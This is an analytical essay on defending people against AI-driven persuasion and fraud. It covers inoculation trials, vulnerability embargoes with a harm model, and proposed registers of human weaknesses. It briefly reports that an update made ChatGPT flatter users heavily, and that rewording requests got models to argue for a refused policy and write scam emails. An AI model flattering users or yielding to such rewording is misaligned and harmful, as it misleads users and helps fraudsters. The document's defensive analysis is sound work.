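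There is much less evidence for training people to resist AI persuaders. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had people play the part of a language model in training, for example by predicting the next word and choosing the reply that would earn a higher reward. A chatbot then asked them to donate to a charity, pressed them for money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. Compared with a video on the history of AI, this tutorial lowered the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. The drop in the share of people persuaded is smaller. If the chatbot would otherwise have persuaded half of them, it would still persuade 37%.

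With only 274 participants, the result was barely significant, and the chatbot made its attempt in the same session as the tutorial. The success rate fell for the real charity as well as for the malicious request, so the tutorial may partly have made people warier in general. (Those who did donate to the charity gave somewhat more than donors in the control group.)

### Inoculation

Inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people a weakened version of a misleading argument and explains the trick before they encounter the full version. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran five trials with 11,759 people to see how long the protection lasts.

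In the first trial, participants read a text meant to protect them against the false claim that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. They saw a misleading petition making this claim, either immediately or after a delay, and then estimated how many scientists agree on the cause. The second trial used *Bad News*, a game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it on an imaginary social network. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the treated and untreated groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

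| Treatment | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |

The text lost about half its effect within eight days, and the decline then slowed. A second dose after about eight days raised the effect at 29 days to 0.48, but the improvement over a single dose was not statistically significant. Short videos could also remain effective for a month. The best predictor of lasting protection was how much people remembered, so other demands on their memory can weaken it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, estimates that protection lasts a week or more, and can last three months or more with reminders.

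Most of this evidence concerns posts, headlines and articles. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that inoculation helps people tell true from false without making them distrust everything. It is unclear whether this benefit carries over to conversations where helpful and manipulative replies alternate and the user has to decide during the chat. Recognizing manipulation may also not be enough. In five studies with 7,286 people, inoculation made people better at spotting emotional manipulation, but it made them better at judging what was true only when they also received a prompt to think about accuracy.

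AI persuasion may also give people less to recognize. Inoculation often teaches them to notice tactics such as emotional language, but a chatbot that argues with facts and evidence may use none of these. Wrong figures are hard to spot unless people check them, which few do in the middle of a conversation.

### Changes outside the mind

A developer can fix a weakness in its model by changing the model, which is the closest equivalent to a software patch. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Users did not have to install or learn anything. OpenAI had tested the update before release but missed the problem because none of its release tests measured flattery. Developers need tests for manipulation to catch such problems before release.

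Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this has worked less well. Before their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked whether GPT-5.6 would argue for each of the 60 policies. It refused only one, a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals", and did so in five of ten attempts. When they reworded the policy to say that some people on lower incomes "may pay more tax", the model argued for it in all ten attempts. Arguing for a tax policy is legitimate, so refusing protected nobody in particular. But Heiding and Lermen found that rewording requests also got several leading models to write scam emails.

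Usage monitoring can catch some of what refusals miss. A single request for a friendly email to a retired person looks harmless, but a thousand from one account in an afternoon look suspicious. The developer, unlike the recipients, can see that pattern and close the account, though the owner may open another or move to a competitor. Monitoring also means the company analyzes what its customers write, and honest campaigns send many similar messages too.

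Platforms can look for AI-written text, but Shevlane and Dafoe gave two reasons to doubt that this will be enough. First, an attacker can test text against the detector and keep what gets through. In 2019, the team that built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, filtered its output through their own detector. The articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them. Second, detection may be impractical even when it works. To catch a cloned voice, a phone company might have to monitor everyone's calls. Suppose one call in 100,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches all of these but wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each cloned voice it caught.

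Looking at how accounts behave is more promising, because an operator who runs dozens of them has to create them, connect them to the internet and post from them. Reddit said it had identified most of the Zurich accounts, although the forum's users had not. Stricter checks on new accounts would make such operations more expensive, but would burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Banks and employers can limit the harm without making people harder to fool. With a call-back check, an employee who gets a phone request for money hangs up and dials a number already on file, which works however good the imitation is. The criminals who imitated the German chief executive later called to ask for a second payment, but the employee noticed that the call came from an Austrian number and did not pay. A call-back rule could have stopped the first payment, if the employee had followed it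 despite an urgent demand from someone who sounded like the boss.

A payment delay gives the victim or the bank time to think again. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Rules that took effect the same month require them to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000, which gives them a financial reason to stop it. Like a software patch that breaks a working feature, the delay sometimes holds up a legitimate purchase. It also does little for a victim who still believes the scammer three days later and tells the bank to go ahead.

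Employees can also protect each other by reporting fake emails. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 fake emails that had drawn both clicks and reports, and nine of them were reported before anyone clicked. A security team could then remove the email from every inbox, but it would probably need to automate this, because the first report typically came about half an hour before the first click. The method works best when everyone receives the same email. AI makes it easy to write a different one for each employee, and a report about one may then do little to help the team find the others.

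### When the attacker runs an open-weight model

Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers can train the refusals out of their copy, and no company sees their prompts. They can also ignore any rule about revealing intent until someone catches them. Such a model can still be a strong persuader, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small Llama model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The fixes that still work are those controlled by someone other than the attacker, whether that is the user, a platform, an employer or a bank.

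| Fix | Who applies it | Measured effect | How long it lasts | Does it survive an open-weight attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing the chatbot's intent | The operator | Shift falls from 13.1 to 6.3 points | Tested only straight after the chat | No, unless someone can enforce it |
| General warning about AI | Anyone who reaches the user first | Shift falls by a quarter to a half | Tested only straight after the chat | Yes |
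| Phishing training | Employers | 1.7 points fewer failures at best in the two large trials | Fades over months | Yes, but the effect is small |
| Inoculation | Schools, platforms, health services | *d* of about 0.75 against misinformation | Weeks, longer with reminders | Probably, but unclear for conversations |
| Refusals and monitoring | The developer | Varies widely by model and wording | Until the attacker rewords or moves | No |
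| Account checks | Platforms | No comparable figure | Until operators adapt | Yes |
| Call-backs and payment delays | Employers and banks | No comparable figure | As long as staff follow the rule | Yes |

The last two rows lack figures partly because companies are reluctant to leave half their accounts or customers unprotected as a control group. The case for call-backs and payment delays rests on how they work, which is easier to reason about than how a lesson affects someone's judgement.

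### How far the pessimism is justified

Shevlane and Dafoe compared social weaknesses with software flaws that vendors can fix quickly and completely. But many software flaws stay unpatched on users' machines long after a patch is available, as did those exploited by the worms of 2001.

Defences against phishing are neglected in the same way. Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key, so a stolen password alone cannot open an account. Sataua (2026), in *‘The gap was not the awareness’*, reported on a survey of security professionals in which nearly one in four said this protection was optional at their company. Most called their company secure, yet 44% said an AI-driven phishing attack had got through in the previous year. The survey shows that many employers do not yet require a well-known fix that does not depend on changing anyone's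 psychology, though it does not show that the attacks got through at the companies where the protection was optional.

Where organizations do apply such a fix, it can work far better than training. Google began requiring its employees to log in with physical security keys in early 2017, and in 2018 it said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. Employees were presumably about as easy to deceive as before, but the key checks the website's address and will not work on a fake site, so an employee can be fooled without giving the attacker access.

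The best answer to the example of the faked voice is a rule that a phone call is never enough to move money. An energy company can adopt that rule and still let its staff trust familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe expected many cases to have some technical, institutional or behavioural solution, and claimed only that social weaknesses are harder to patch on average. The trials of training and inoculation support that claim for fixes that try to make people harder to manipulate, since the effects are mostly small or short-lived. The claim is much less convincing for fraud, because the criminal needs a password or a payment and an institution can guard both.

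Political persuasion has no such checkpoint. Someone who changes their mind about a policy after nine minutes with a chatbot can vote accordingly without any institution's approval, and few people would want an institution to have the power to delay that vote for 72 hours while it checked where the opinion came from.

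## What an embargo would achieve

An embargo can give defenders the time they need to build defences. In software, it lets the vendor write and test a fix before most attackers know about the flaw. The end date also gives the vendor a reason to finish, because its customers will then be able to read about any flaw it hasn't fixed.

Both effects can carry over to a finding about a particular product. If the maker of a companion app learns that a paper on its guilt-inducing farewells will come out in 90 days, it has time and a reason to remove them. The imagined finding about people over 75 and messages about their bank accounts is different, because no vendor would be embarrassed when the embargo ends. The embargo keeps the result from criminals for only three months, and older people are better off afterwards only if someone, such as a bank or an email provider, has used that time to prepare.

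Even those three months help little if criminals discover the same thing themselves, so the value of an embargo depends on how often that happens.

### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured how often software flaws are rediscovered and got very different answers. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) collected records of more than 2,600 flaws, mostly serious ones, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%, but it ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL (2 of 57 flaws) to 21.9% for Android (77 of 352). For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report.

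This method misses some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw that is already public, so Herr and colleagues could observe only the period between the first report and the public notice. The method also misses rediscoveries by attackers, who don't report the flaws they find to the vendor.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private stockpile of flaws that the vendors did not know about. According to CyberScoop, others had discovered 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that the stockpile was small and perhaps not typical, and that the study measured how often flaws became public, which is not quite the same as how often another attacker finds one and keeps it secret. Stockpile owners probably keep flaws that are hard to find, whereas bug reports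 include many easy ones, which may explain much of the gap between the two studies.

In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Ablon, Herr and colleagues give two possible explanations for a low rediscovery rate. Flaws may be hard to find, so one that is kept secret will probably stay secret. Or there may be so many that two people searching the same program seldom find the same one, so fixing one protects users very little. Either would be an argument for keeping a flaw secret, though even a small chance of rediscovery may be too much if the flaw is dangerous.

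*SoK*, a survey from November 2026, still cites the 5.7% estimate, but the data behind that estimate end in 2016, long before AI models could search code for flaws.

### Embargoes under strain in 2026

By mid-2026, AI tools had greatly increased the number of software flaws people found. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449, up from 309 a year earlier, according to Carrier Management (2026). Microsoft disclosed 642 that month, nearly five times as many as the previous July, and one Chrome update fixed 433, compared with 11 a year before.

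People who run similar tools on the same code also tend to find the same flaws. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which distributes Linux, reported that independent groups using AI were sending in duplicates during the embargo period (quoted in Bagnall, 2026). In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, said duplicate reports had made its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*).

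Some maintainers began to doubt that embargoes were worth the trouble. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, asked oss-security, a public mailing list on open-source security, whether they were. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that an AI model had found. The projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but handling so many reports in secret was causing accidental leaks and kept most of the community from helping with fixes. Developers were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to save time.

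Tarreau (2026), who was working on the kernel's rules for reporting bugs, replied that "embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed while a fix is withheld. Tarreau had mostly stopped using embargoes and instead released fixes at once, with unnecessary details removed from their descriptions.

The other side had good arguments. Colleagues told Stanley that AI services were slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with AI amounted to saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. They also thought that text entered into an AI service would take about six months to reach a new model, after a 90-day embargo had ended. Dahlman (2026) added that the open-source security lists accepted embargoes of at most 14 days anyway. Stanley eventually advised colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

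Much depends on who the second finder is. Jacob Bachmeyer pointed out that if it is an honest researcher, the maintainers get a duplicate report, and if it is an attacker, they get an attack while they are still carefully keeping the secret. Bachmeyer saw duplicates as a possible sign that a flaw is easy to find and that the embargo should end early. ROI AI (2026), a company promoting AI analysis of security reports, thought that publishing reports was careless, since it put maintainers under time pressure and gave attackers a map. (Bachmeyer suspected that an AI was writing the company's messages.)

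The Linux kernel document *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers often report such bugs on the same day. They should still withhold the code that triggers the bug and offer it to the maintainers privately. For other bugs, a finished fix can wait up to 7 days before release, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow for testing and a coordinated rollout.

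Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that somebody still has to look for a flaw that anyone could find, and that announcing it attracts attackers who would never have looked. The objection is fair, because duplicate reports show how fast other researchers find a flaw, and attackers may be slower. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reported a count of 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. But among all the flaws that attackers used, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80.

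### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

An embargo can also fail because the right people do not know about it. Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, let anyone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of the machine. The security company Theori used an AI tool to find the flaw, which had been in the kernel since 2017. According to UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability Copy Fail* (2026), Theori told the kernel's security team on 23 March, the fix entered the kernel's source code on 1 April, and Theori published on 29 April. By the next day there were reports of attacks.

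The fix took nine days, which left four weeks for Linux distributions, which package the kernel for users, to pass it on. Theori had given the kernel team a working exploit, but learned only later that the distributions do not automatically receive such details. James (2026), a developer at the distribution Gentoo, complained that the kernel's public records gave little sign of how serious the flaw was. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* reported that the major distributions had issued patches before publication, but UCLA warned on 30 April that the flaw still affected most of them.

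The fix for Copy Fail was incomplete. On 30 April, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a related problem, later called Dirty Frag, and someone else reported part of it nine hours later. On 7 May a third party published an exploit, and Kim released the full details the same day. Users had no patch yet, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*, though two distributions had one by the next day.

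*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) explains how the secret may have got out. Kim had followed the kernel's usual practice of posting a fix publicly without mentioning that it concerned security, and someone noticed what it was for. The post's author showed the fix to three AI models, and all three recognized it as a security patch. The author favours very short embargoes, partly because long ones make a flaw seem less urgent than it is.

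It is unclear how much of this applies to persuasion. AI tools find software flaws quickly in part because they can run the program and see whether an attack works, but they need people to test whether a message works. Few manipulators could collect enough conversations in a summer to train a reward model like Hackenburg and colleagues'. But many campaigners would think of the team's best prompt, a request for facts and evidence, without reading any research. Some persuasion methods may therefore stay secret for years and others for only a few weeks.

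### Comparing delay, publication and silence

A simple calculation with illustrative inputs shows how rediscovery and defence interact. Like Rescorla's inequality, it compares the expected harm from different choices, but also accounts for time and for defences that only partly work.

Suppose that attackers who have a method, and face no defence, cause harm at a rate of $h$ a year. Publication gives them the method immediately. Before publication, the probability that they have found it themselves by time $t$ is

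$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of rediscovery per year. A defence that removes a share $\varphi$ of the harm is ready at time $D$, provided that someone publishes the finding by then. Without publication, there is no defence. The calculation covers $T = 3$ years, with $D = 0.25$ years, or three months.

If the researcher publishes at once, attackers do full damage until the defence arrives and reduced damage after that:

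$$H_{\text{now}} = hD + (1-\varphi)\,h\,(T-D)$$

With an embargo that ends when the defence is ready, attackers can do damage in the first three months only if they find the method themselves. After that, the harm is the same as before:

$$H_{\text{embargo}} = h\int_0^D \left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt + (1-\varphi)\,h\,(T-D) = h\left(D - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda D}}{\lambda}\right) + (1-\varphi)\,h\,(T-D)$$

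If the researcher never publishes, rediscovery is the only way for attackers to get the method, but nothing stops them once they have it:

$$H_{\text{never}} = h\left(T - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}\right)$$

Take a software flaw with a complete fix, so $\varphi = 1$, and let $\lambda = 0.2$. This means an 18% chance of rediscovery within a year, which is fairly high by the standards of the 2017 studies. Immediate publication costs $0.25h$, the damage of the three months before the fix. The embargo reduces this to

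$$h\left(0.25 - \frac{1-e^{-0.05}}{0.2}\right) \approx 0.006h$$

For a persuasion method, let $\varphi = 0.1$. Immediate publication then results in harm of $0.25h + 0.9 \times 2.75h \approx 2.73h$, an embargo in $0.006h + 0.9 \times 2.75h \approx 2.48h$, and silence in only $0.74h$. An obvious method has a much higher $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 5$, attackers take about ten weeks on average to find it.

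| Finding | $\lambda$ | $\varphi$ | Publish at once | Publish after three months | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.2 | 1 | $0.25h$ | $0.006h$ | $0.74h$ |
| Persuasion method, hard to find | 0.2 | 0.1 | $2.73h$ | $2.48h$ | $0.74h$ |
| Persuasion method, obvious | 5 | 0.1 | $2.73h$ | $2.58h$ | $2.80h$ |

Compared with immediate publication, the embargo prevents the same amount of harm, about $0.24h$, for the software flaw and for the hard-to-find persuasion method. This is 98% of the harm from the software flaw but only 9% of the harm from the persuasion method, because attackers then have 33 months to use the method against a weak defence.

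There is also no reason to end the embargo on that persuasion method after three months, because three more months would reduce the harm by another $0.21h$, and the three months after that by nearly as much. For the software flaw, three more months would slightly increase the harm, since users would be waiting for a fix that already exists.

This follows from a general rule. Suppose the defence is ready and can start on the day of publication, and let $s$ be the probability that attackers still lack the method. If they do lack it, another day of silence avoids a share $1-\varphi$ of a day's full harm. If they already have it, silence holds back the defence and costs a share $\varphi$. The expected saving is

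$$s(1-\varphi) - (1-s)\varphi = s - \varphi$$

Silence therefore helps only while $s$ is greater than $\varphi$. If the fix is complete, $\varphi$ is 1 and the researcher should publish as soon as it is ready. If the defence removes a tenth of the harm, silence helps until attackers are 90% likely to have the method. Reaching that point takes more than eleven years at $\lambda = 0.2$ and about five and a half months at $\lambda = 5$. In the second case, waiting the full five and a half months instead of three prevents less than 1% of the harm.

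So delay helps when a good defence is on its way. When none is, an embargo mostly postpones the choice between publishing and withholding. At $\lambda = 0.2$, publishing after three months is better than withholding only if the defence removes at least 73% of the harm. No warning or training described above comes close to that, even straight after people receive it. If the defence removes 10% of the harm, publishing is better only if $\lambda$ is above about 2.1, meaning attackers would take less than six months on average to find the method on their own.

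### What the calculation leaves out

The most important assumption is that there is no defence without publication. Platforms, banks and model developers can act on a private warning. If a private warning led to the same 10% defence after three months, the harm from silence would be about $0.67h$ for the hard-to-find method and $2.53h$ for the obvious one. That is less than the harm from publication in both cases, though only slightly less for the obvious one. Copy Fail is a reason for caution, because a private warning helps only if the people who have to act receive it and can see from it how serious the problem is.

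The calculation also treats attackers as a single group, which makes silence look worse than it is. An attacker who discovers a method may keep it private, whereas publication gives it to everyone at once, including people who would never have found it. Another simplification is the assumption that the rate of rediscovery is constant. Easy discoveries tend to come early, so a method that nobody else has found in two years is probably less likely to be rediscovered than the formula implies.

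But publication has benefits beyond the defence. Other researchers can check the result and build on it, and voters can learn how campaigns try to influence them. The size of $h$ determines whether these benefits are worth the harm, but not which option causes the least harm, since $h$ multiplies every figure in the table. For a method as weak as Kalla's stealthy chatbot, knowing how little it does may be worth even $2.7h$ of harm.

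### Where a fixed wait still makes sense

A fixed wait suits findings about a model that its developer can update. If a chatbot writes scam emails whenever a request takes a certain form, the wait should last until the developer has retrained it or added a filter. That may take less than 90 days, since OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days. Users would have nothing to install, so Project Zero's extra 30 days would be of little use. A firm deadline may be more important than extra time when a maker of companion apps profits from the behaviour.

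Platforms may need longer. If researchers discover how AI accounts get past a social network's checks, the network has to build a new check, make sure it does not block too many real people, and test it on accounts it controls. Other networks probably have the same weakness, and each needs enough detail to understand why the problem is urgent. The researchers should set one publication date for all of them and not let the slowest network extend it repeatedly.

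An imminent election can justify waiting even when no defence is coming, because $h$ is then far from constant. Suppose a study finished six weeks before a referendum shows which false claim about it works best on undecided voters. Publishing the study before the vote could do real damage, but publishing it afterwards would do very little, so the wait can end when the polls close. The chance that a manipulator finds the same thing within those six weeks is about 2% at $\lambda = 0.2$ and about 44% at $\lambda = 5$. This reasoning works for a finding about one particular vote, but a general persuasion method will be just as useful in later elections, there or elsewhere.

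The parties to an embargo should agree in advance on what would end it early. It should end if the defence is in place or, as in software, if there is evidence that manipulators are already using the method. It should also end if the recipient says it will not act, because waiting then has no purpose. If a second team reports the same result, the parties should at least review the embargo, because the report suggests that $\lambda$ is higher than assumed.

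If the deadline passes without a defence, the right response depends on who could have provided one. If a developer ignored a report about its own model, the researchers should publish, or the developer will not worry about the next deadline. Publication makes less sense for the finding about people over 75, because if the banks do nothing for 90 days, releasing the most effective message would mainly hurt their customers. For a finding like that, the researchers should reconsider at the deadline whether to publish, and tell the banks at the start that they will do so.

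## A public register of human weaknesses

When the embargo on a software flaw ends, the flaw normally gets a numbered entry in the CVE list, so that everyone dealing with it can tell they mean the same problem. Several people have proposed similar lists of the human weaknesses that scammers and manipulators exploit. A fraud-prevention company published the most detailed of these in June 2026.

### How the CVE list works

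The entry for Heartbleed, CVE-2014-0160, names the product (OpenSSL) and the affected versions (1.0.1 to 1.0.1f), describes the bug in a few lines and links to advisories. An administrator can check which version a server runs and install 1.0.1g, the first fixed version. Scanning programs can check thousands of machines the same way.

Hundreds of organizations, known as numbering authorities, write these entries. Many are vendors that cover their own products, and others are research groups, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority whose scope best fits the flaw, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real and, if so,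 tells another authority to assign the number. MITRE also accepts valid requests from people who find a flaw when the vendor is unwilling to cooperate or cannot be reached, so a vendor cannot keep a flaw off the list by ignoring it.

An entry must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, and link to a public source. It does not need to include a fix. Authorities count two flaws separately if someone could fix one without fixing the other. Products that share the same faulty code share one number.

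The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws by type. Heartbleed, for example, is an out-of-bounds read, meaning the program reads memory past the point where it should stop. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, using factors such as how difficult the attack is and what access the attacker needs. A score of 9 or more is critical. These scores are rough. The version in use in 2014 gave Heartbleed 5.0, and a later version gives it 7.5.

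### Size, backlog and funding in 2026

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts the programme's own records. By 5 December, the list had gained about 109,000 entries in 2026, compared with about 47,800 in all of 2025. It gained 17,223 in November, nearly six times as many as in November 2025.

The US standards agency NIST runs a separate database that adds severity scores and product lists to CVE entries. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to add details to every entry. It moved unfinished entries from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category, without saying how many there were, and stopped routinely adding its own score where the numbering authority had supplied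 one. NIST now prioritizes flaws that attackers already use, flaws in critical software, and flaws in software the federal government uses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

The missing details make the list less useful. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, said that a "huge and growing percentage" of new entries have no machine-readable identifier for the software. Without one, a scanning program may not be able to tell which machines the entry applies to. Starks (2026) quoted this in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* as a criticism of the September plan by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to improve CVE data quality.

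The US government has been the programme's only funder, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out. In April 2025 the contract with MITRE almost lapsed before CISA extended it. The contract was worth $57.8 million, with options until March 2026, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*. In January 2026 the programme's board was told to expect "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes quoted on longform.social (2026). CISA calls the programme fully funded. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, cited unnamed sources who said the programme had moved to a protected line in the agency's budget.

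### The grandparent scam as a register entry

In a grandparent scam, a caller tells an older person that a grandchild is in custody and needs bail money immediately. Ben, Rahav and colleagues (2026) use this scam in *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* to show how a CVE for human weaknesses might work. They all work for Charm Security, a fraud-prevention firm.

The framework sorts scams into 21 families according to the kind of trust they exploit, such as trust in a bank, a romantic partner or an employer. Each entry combines a family with a persona, which is the role the scammer plays, and a set of psychological tactics. The bail entry looks like this, slightly shortened:

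| Field | HVE-2026-AUTH-0042 |
|---|---|
| Family | Authority impersonation |
| Persona | Authority figure (police) |
| Tactics | Authority, urgency, fear, complicity |
| Channel | Phone |
| Grooming | None beyond a single call |
| Warning signs | The words "bail", "police" and "wire"; demands for secrecy; refusal to hang up; pressure to act before checking |
| Response during the scam | Delay the payment; ask for a case number and check it through an official channel |
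| Response afterwards | Record the caller's number and where the money went; offer the victim emotional support |

Ben and colleagues classify this scam inconsistently. They file the sample entry under authority impersonation, but their full list puts grandparent scams and urgent requests for bail under family emergencies. This matters because a defender who cannot match a call to a specific entry falls back on the response for its category, which might be checking a case number with the police for an authority scam, while the obvious check for a family emergency is to phone the grandchild.

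A separate register, the Human Weakness Enumeration (HWE), describes victims. The HWE entry paired with the bail scam is "Social Isolation with Authority Bias". Other entries could include a person's age band, financial literacy or recent life events. Ben and colleagues keep the two registers apart because one scam can exploit many weaknesses, each of which can also make people vulnerable to many other scams.

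The severity score, from 0 to 10, combines a base score for the attack's impact and sophistication with a context score for the victim's state of mind and how closely the victim matches the people the scam works on. The severity of the bail scam therefore depends on the victim. Ben and colleagues rate it as high for an isolated person who defers to authority, and lower for a working-age adult who is short of money but not especially deferential to authority. They give no number for either rating, but they score an investment scam at 8.7 and label it critical, although 8.7 would only be high on the CVSS scale.

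The framework's "human vulnerability patches" are instructions for intervening during a scam. An AI agent follows the conversation and estimates how strongly the scammer is influencing the victim. If the victim is still thinking clearly, the agent says outright that police officers do not ask for wire transfers. If the victim is more agitated, the agent imposes a 30-second pause and suggests talking to someone they trust. If the victim is in full panic, the agent avoids contradicting them, matches their emotional tone and gradually steers them towards checking the story. Ben and colleagues argue that contradicting people at that stage can make them more committed to paying.

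They also acknowledge that most of this is untested:

- The parts of the severity score, their weights and the thresholds for each level of intervention are only illustrative. Ben and colleagues still have to check whether higher scores go with larger losses, slower escapes and less successful interventions.
- They have not published how often two people would classify the same scam in the same way, or how accurately an AI classifier does it. Their own two places for the bail scam suggest that agreement may be a problem.
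- They call it an open question which patches work best, particularly for victims in full panic.
- They want the 21 families to cover more than 98% of cases, but this is a target rather than a result.

Until someone does this work, a score of 8.7 is closer to an expert's opinion than to a measurement. The victim half of the score also relies on signs of a victim's vulnerabilities, which Ben and colleagues note are often missing in live phone calls. The agent then assumes a neutral default, so in many cases the victim register would add nothing to the score of a phone scam like the bail scam.

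### Four levels of access

Ben and colleagues do not make the whole register public. They set different rules for each part:

| Part of the register | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Attack entries | Researchers and defenders who prove who they are |
| Victim profiles | Vetted banks, phone companies, victim-support groups and police, under a signed agreement |
| Full patches | Organizations that use them |
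| Severity scores | Anyone can cite the totals; only numbering authorities see the weights and worked examples |

Ben and colleagues restrict the victim profiles most carefully because banks could use them to decide whom to warn, but criminals could also use them to decide whom to call. Scammers already know their own methods, so they would learn little from the attack entries. The risk of disclosing the patches falls in between. A scammer who has read the bank's script can prepare the victim for it, but Ben and colleagues accept that keeping the script secret is not a strong defence either.

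They describe the open part of the register as following the CVE model, but the CVE rules are stricter. CVE numbering authorities must publish information about the flaws they number without requiring a login, and may not assign numbers to flaws that will stay secret. Outsiders can also recalculate a CVSS score from its published formula. Hiding the weights of the human version may stop scammers from designing calls that score low, but it also prevents a bank's customers and rival researchers from checking whether a score is sensible.

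### Other catalogues

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, an online reference work, defines human vulnerabilities as "potentialities for misuse" rather than weaknesses. Its main example is reciprocity, the norm that people should return favours. Society could hardly function without it, but a manipulator can exploit it by giving someone a small gift before asking for something bigger. The manipulator can also make a large request that the target will refuse, then a smaller one that looks like a concession the target should reciprocate.

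The taxonomy separates the vulnerability (the need to reciprocate) from the exploit (creating a sense of debt) and the technique (a large request followed by a small one). It also rates each entry's maturity, from "theoretical" through "proof-of-concept" and "observed in the wild" to "well-established". The bail entry has no such rating. Even the taxonomy's highest level shows only that a technique works, not how well or on whom.

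K. Melton's taxonomy describes the mind as a stack of five levels, like the layers of a computer network. The levels are, in order, the "sensory interface", the fast and mostly unconscious "NeuroCompiler", the conscious "mind kernel", the "mesh" and the "cultural substrate". Melton places most successful manipulation in the NeuroCompiler, which can trigger behaviour before conscious doubt can stop it. Schneier (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, found the idea compelling and had not heard anyone else describe cognition this way.

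Some of Schneier's readers were less convinced. One pointed out that Melton is not a neurologist, and others distrusted comparisons between brains and computers. A third objection was that repairing cognitive vulnerabilities "risks crossing into manipulation itself". This also applies to Charm's patch for panicking victims, which steers them without open disagreement. The levels may help people think about where an attack takes effect, but they are not a list of individual problems that a defender could look up.

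A much smaller project, *CHVE* (Common Human Vulnerabilities & Exposures), started as a joke. It copies the CVE numbering and lists authority bias as CHVE-2026-0001. Its template has useful fields for the affected population, the conditions under which the weakness appears, and how reliably someone can exploit it, but contributors do not have to fill in all of them.

### Where the comparison with software fails

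Unlike copies of a program, which behave alike, people differ from one another and from one day to the next. Someone who hangs up on a fake police officer one day may believe another after a bad night's sleep. Even physical vulnerabilities vary. One example in the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy is the Mosquito, a device that drives teenagers away with a high-pitched sound that most older adults cannot hear.

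*CHVE* answers that an attacker who contacts thousands of people does not need any particular one to respond, so a register can list a tendency that works with "non-trivial, repeatable probability". This is reasonable, but such an entry should then give the probability and the group in which it was measured, and the bail entry gives neither.

A register would also have difficulty classifying tendencies that are usually useful, such as obeying a police officer or trusting a familiar voice. Similarly, encryption protects files, and CVE does not list it as a flaw just because criminals also use it to lock victims out of their own files and demand a ransom. Under CVE's rules, getting past an inherently imperfect detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability either. By that standard, the fact that people sometimes fail to spot a liar would not be listed.

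The rule of counting flaws by their fix also leads to an odd result. A call-back check before large transfers could stop the bail scam, the fake bank official and many other impostors, so all of these would share one entry. Authority bias would need several, because a hospital and a bank have to guard against it in different ways. Ben and colleagues use a similar test for their families, merging any two that call for the same response.

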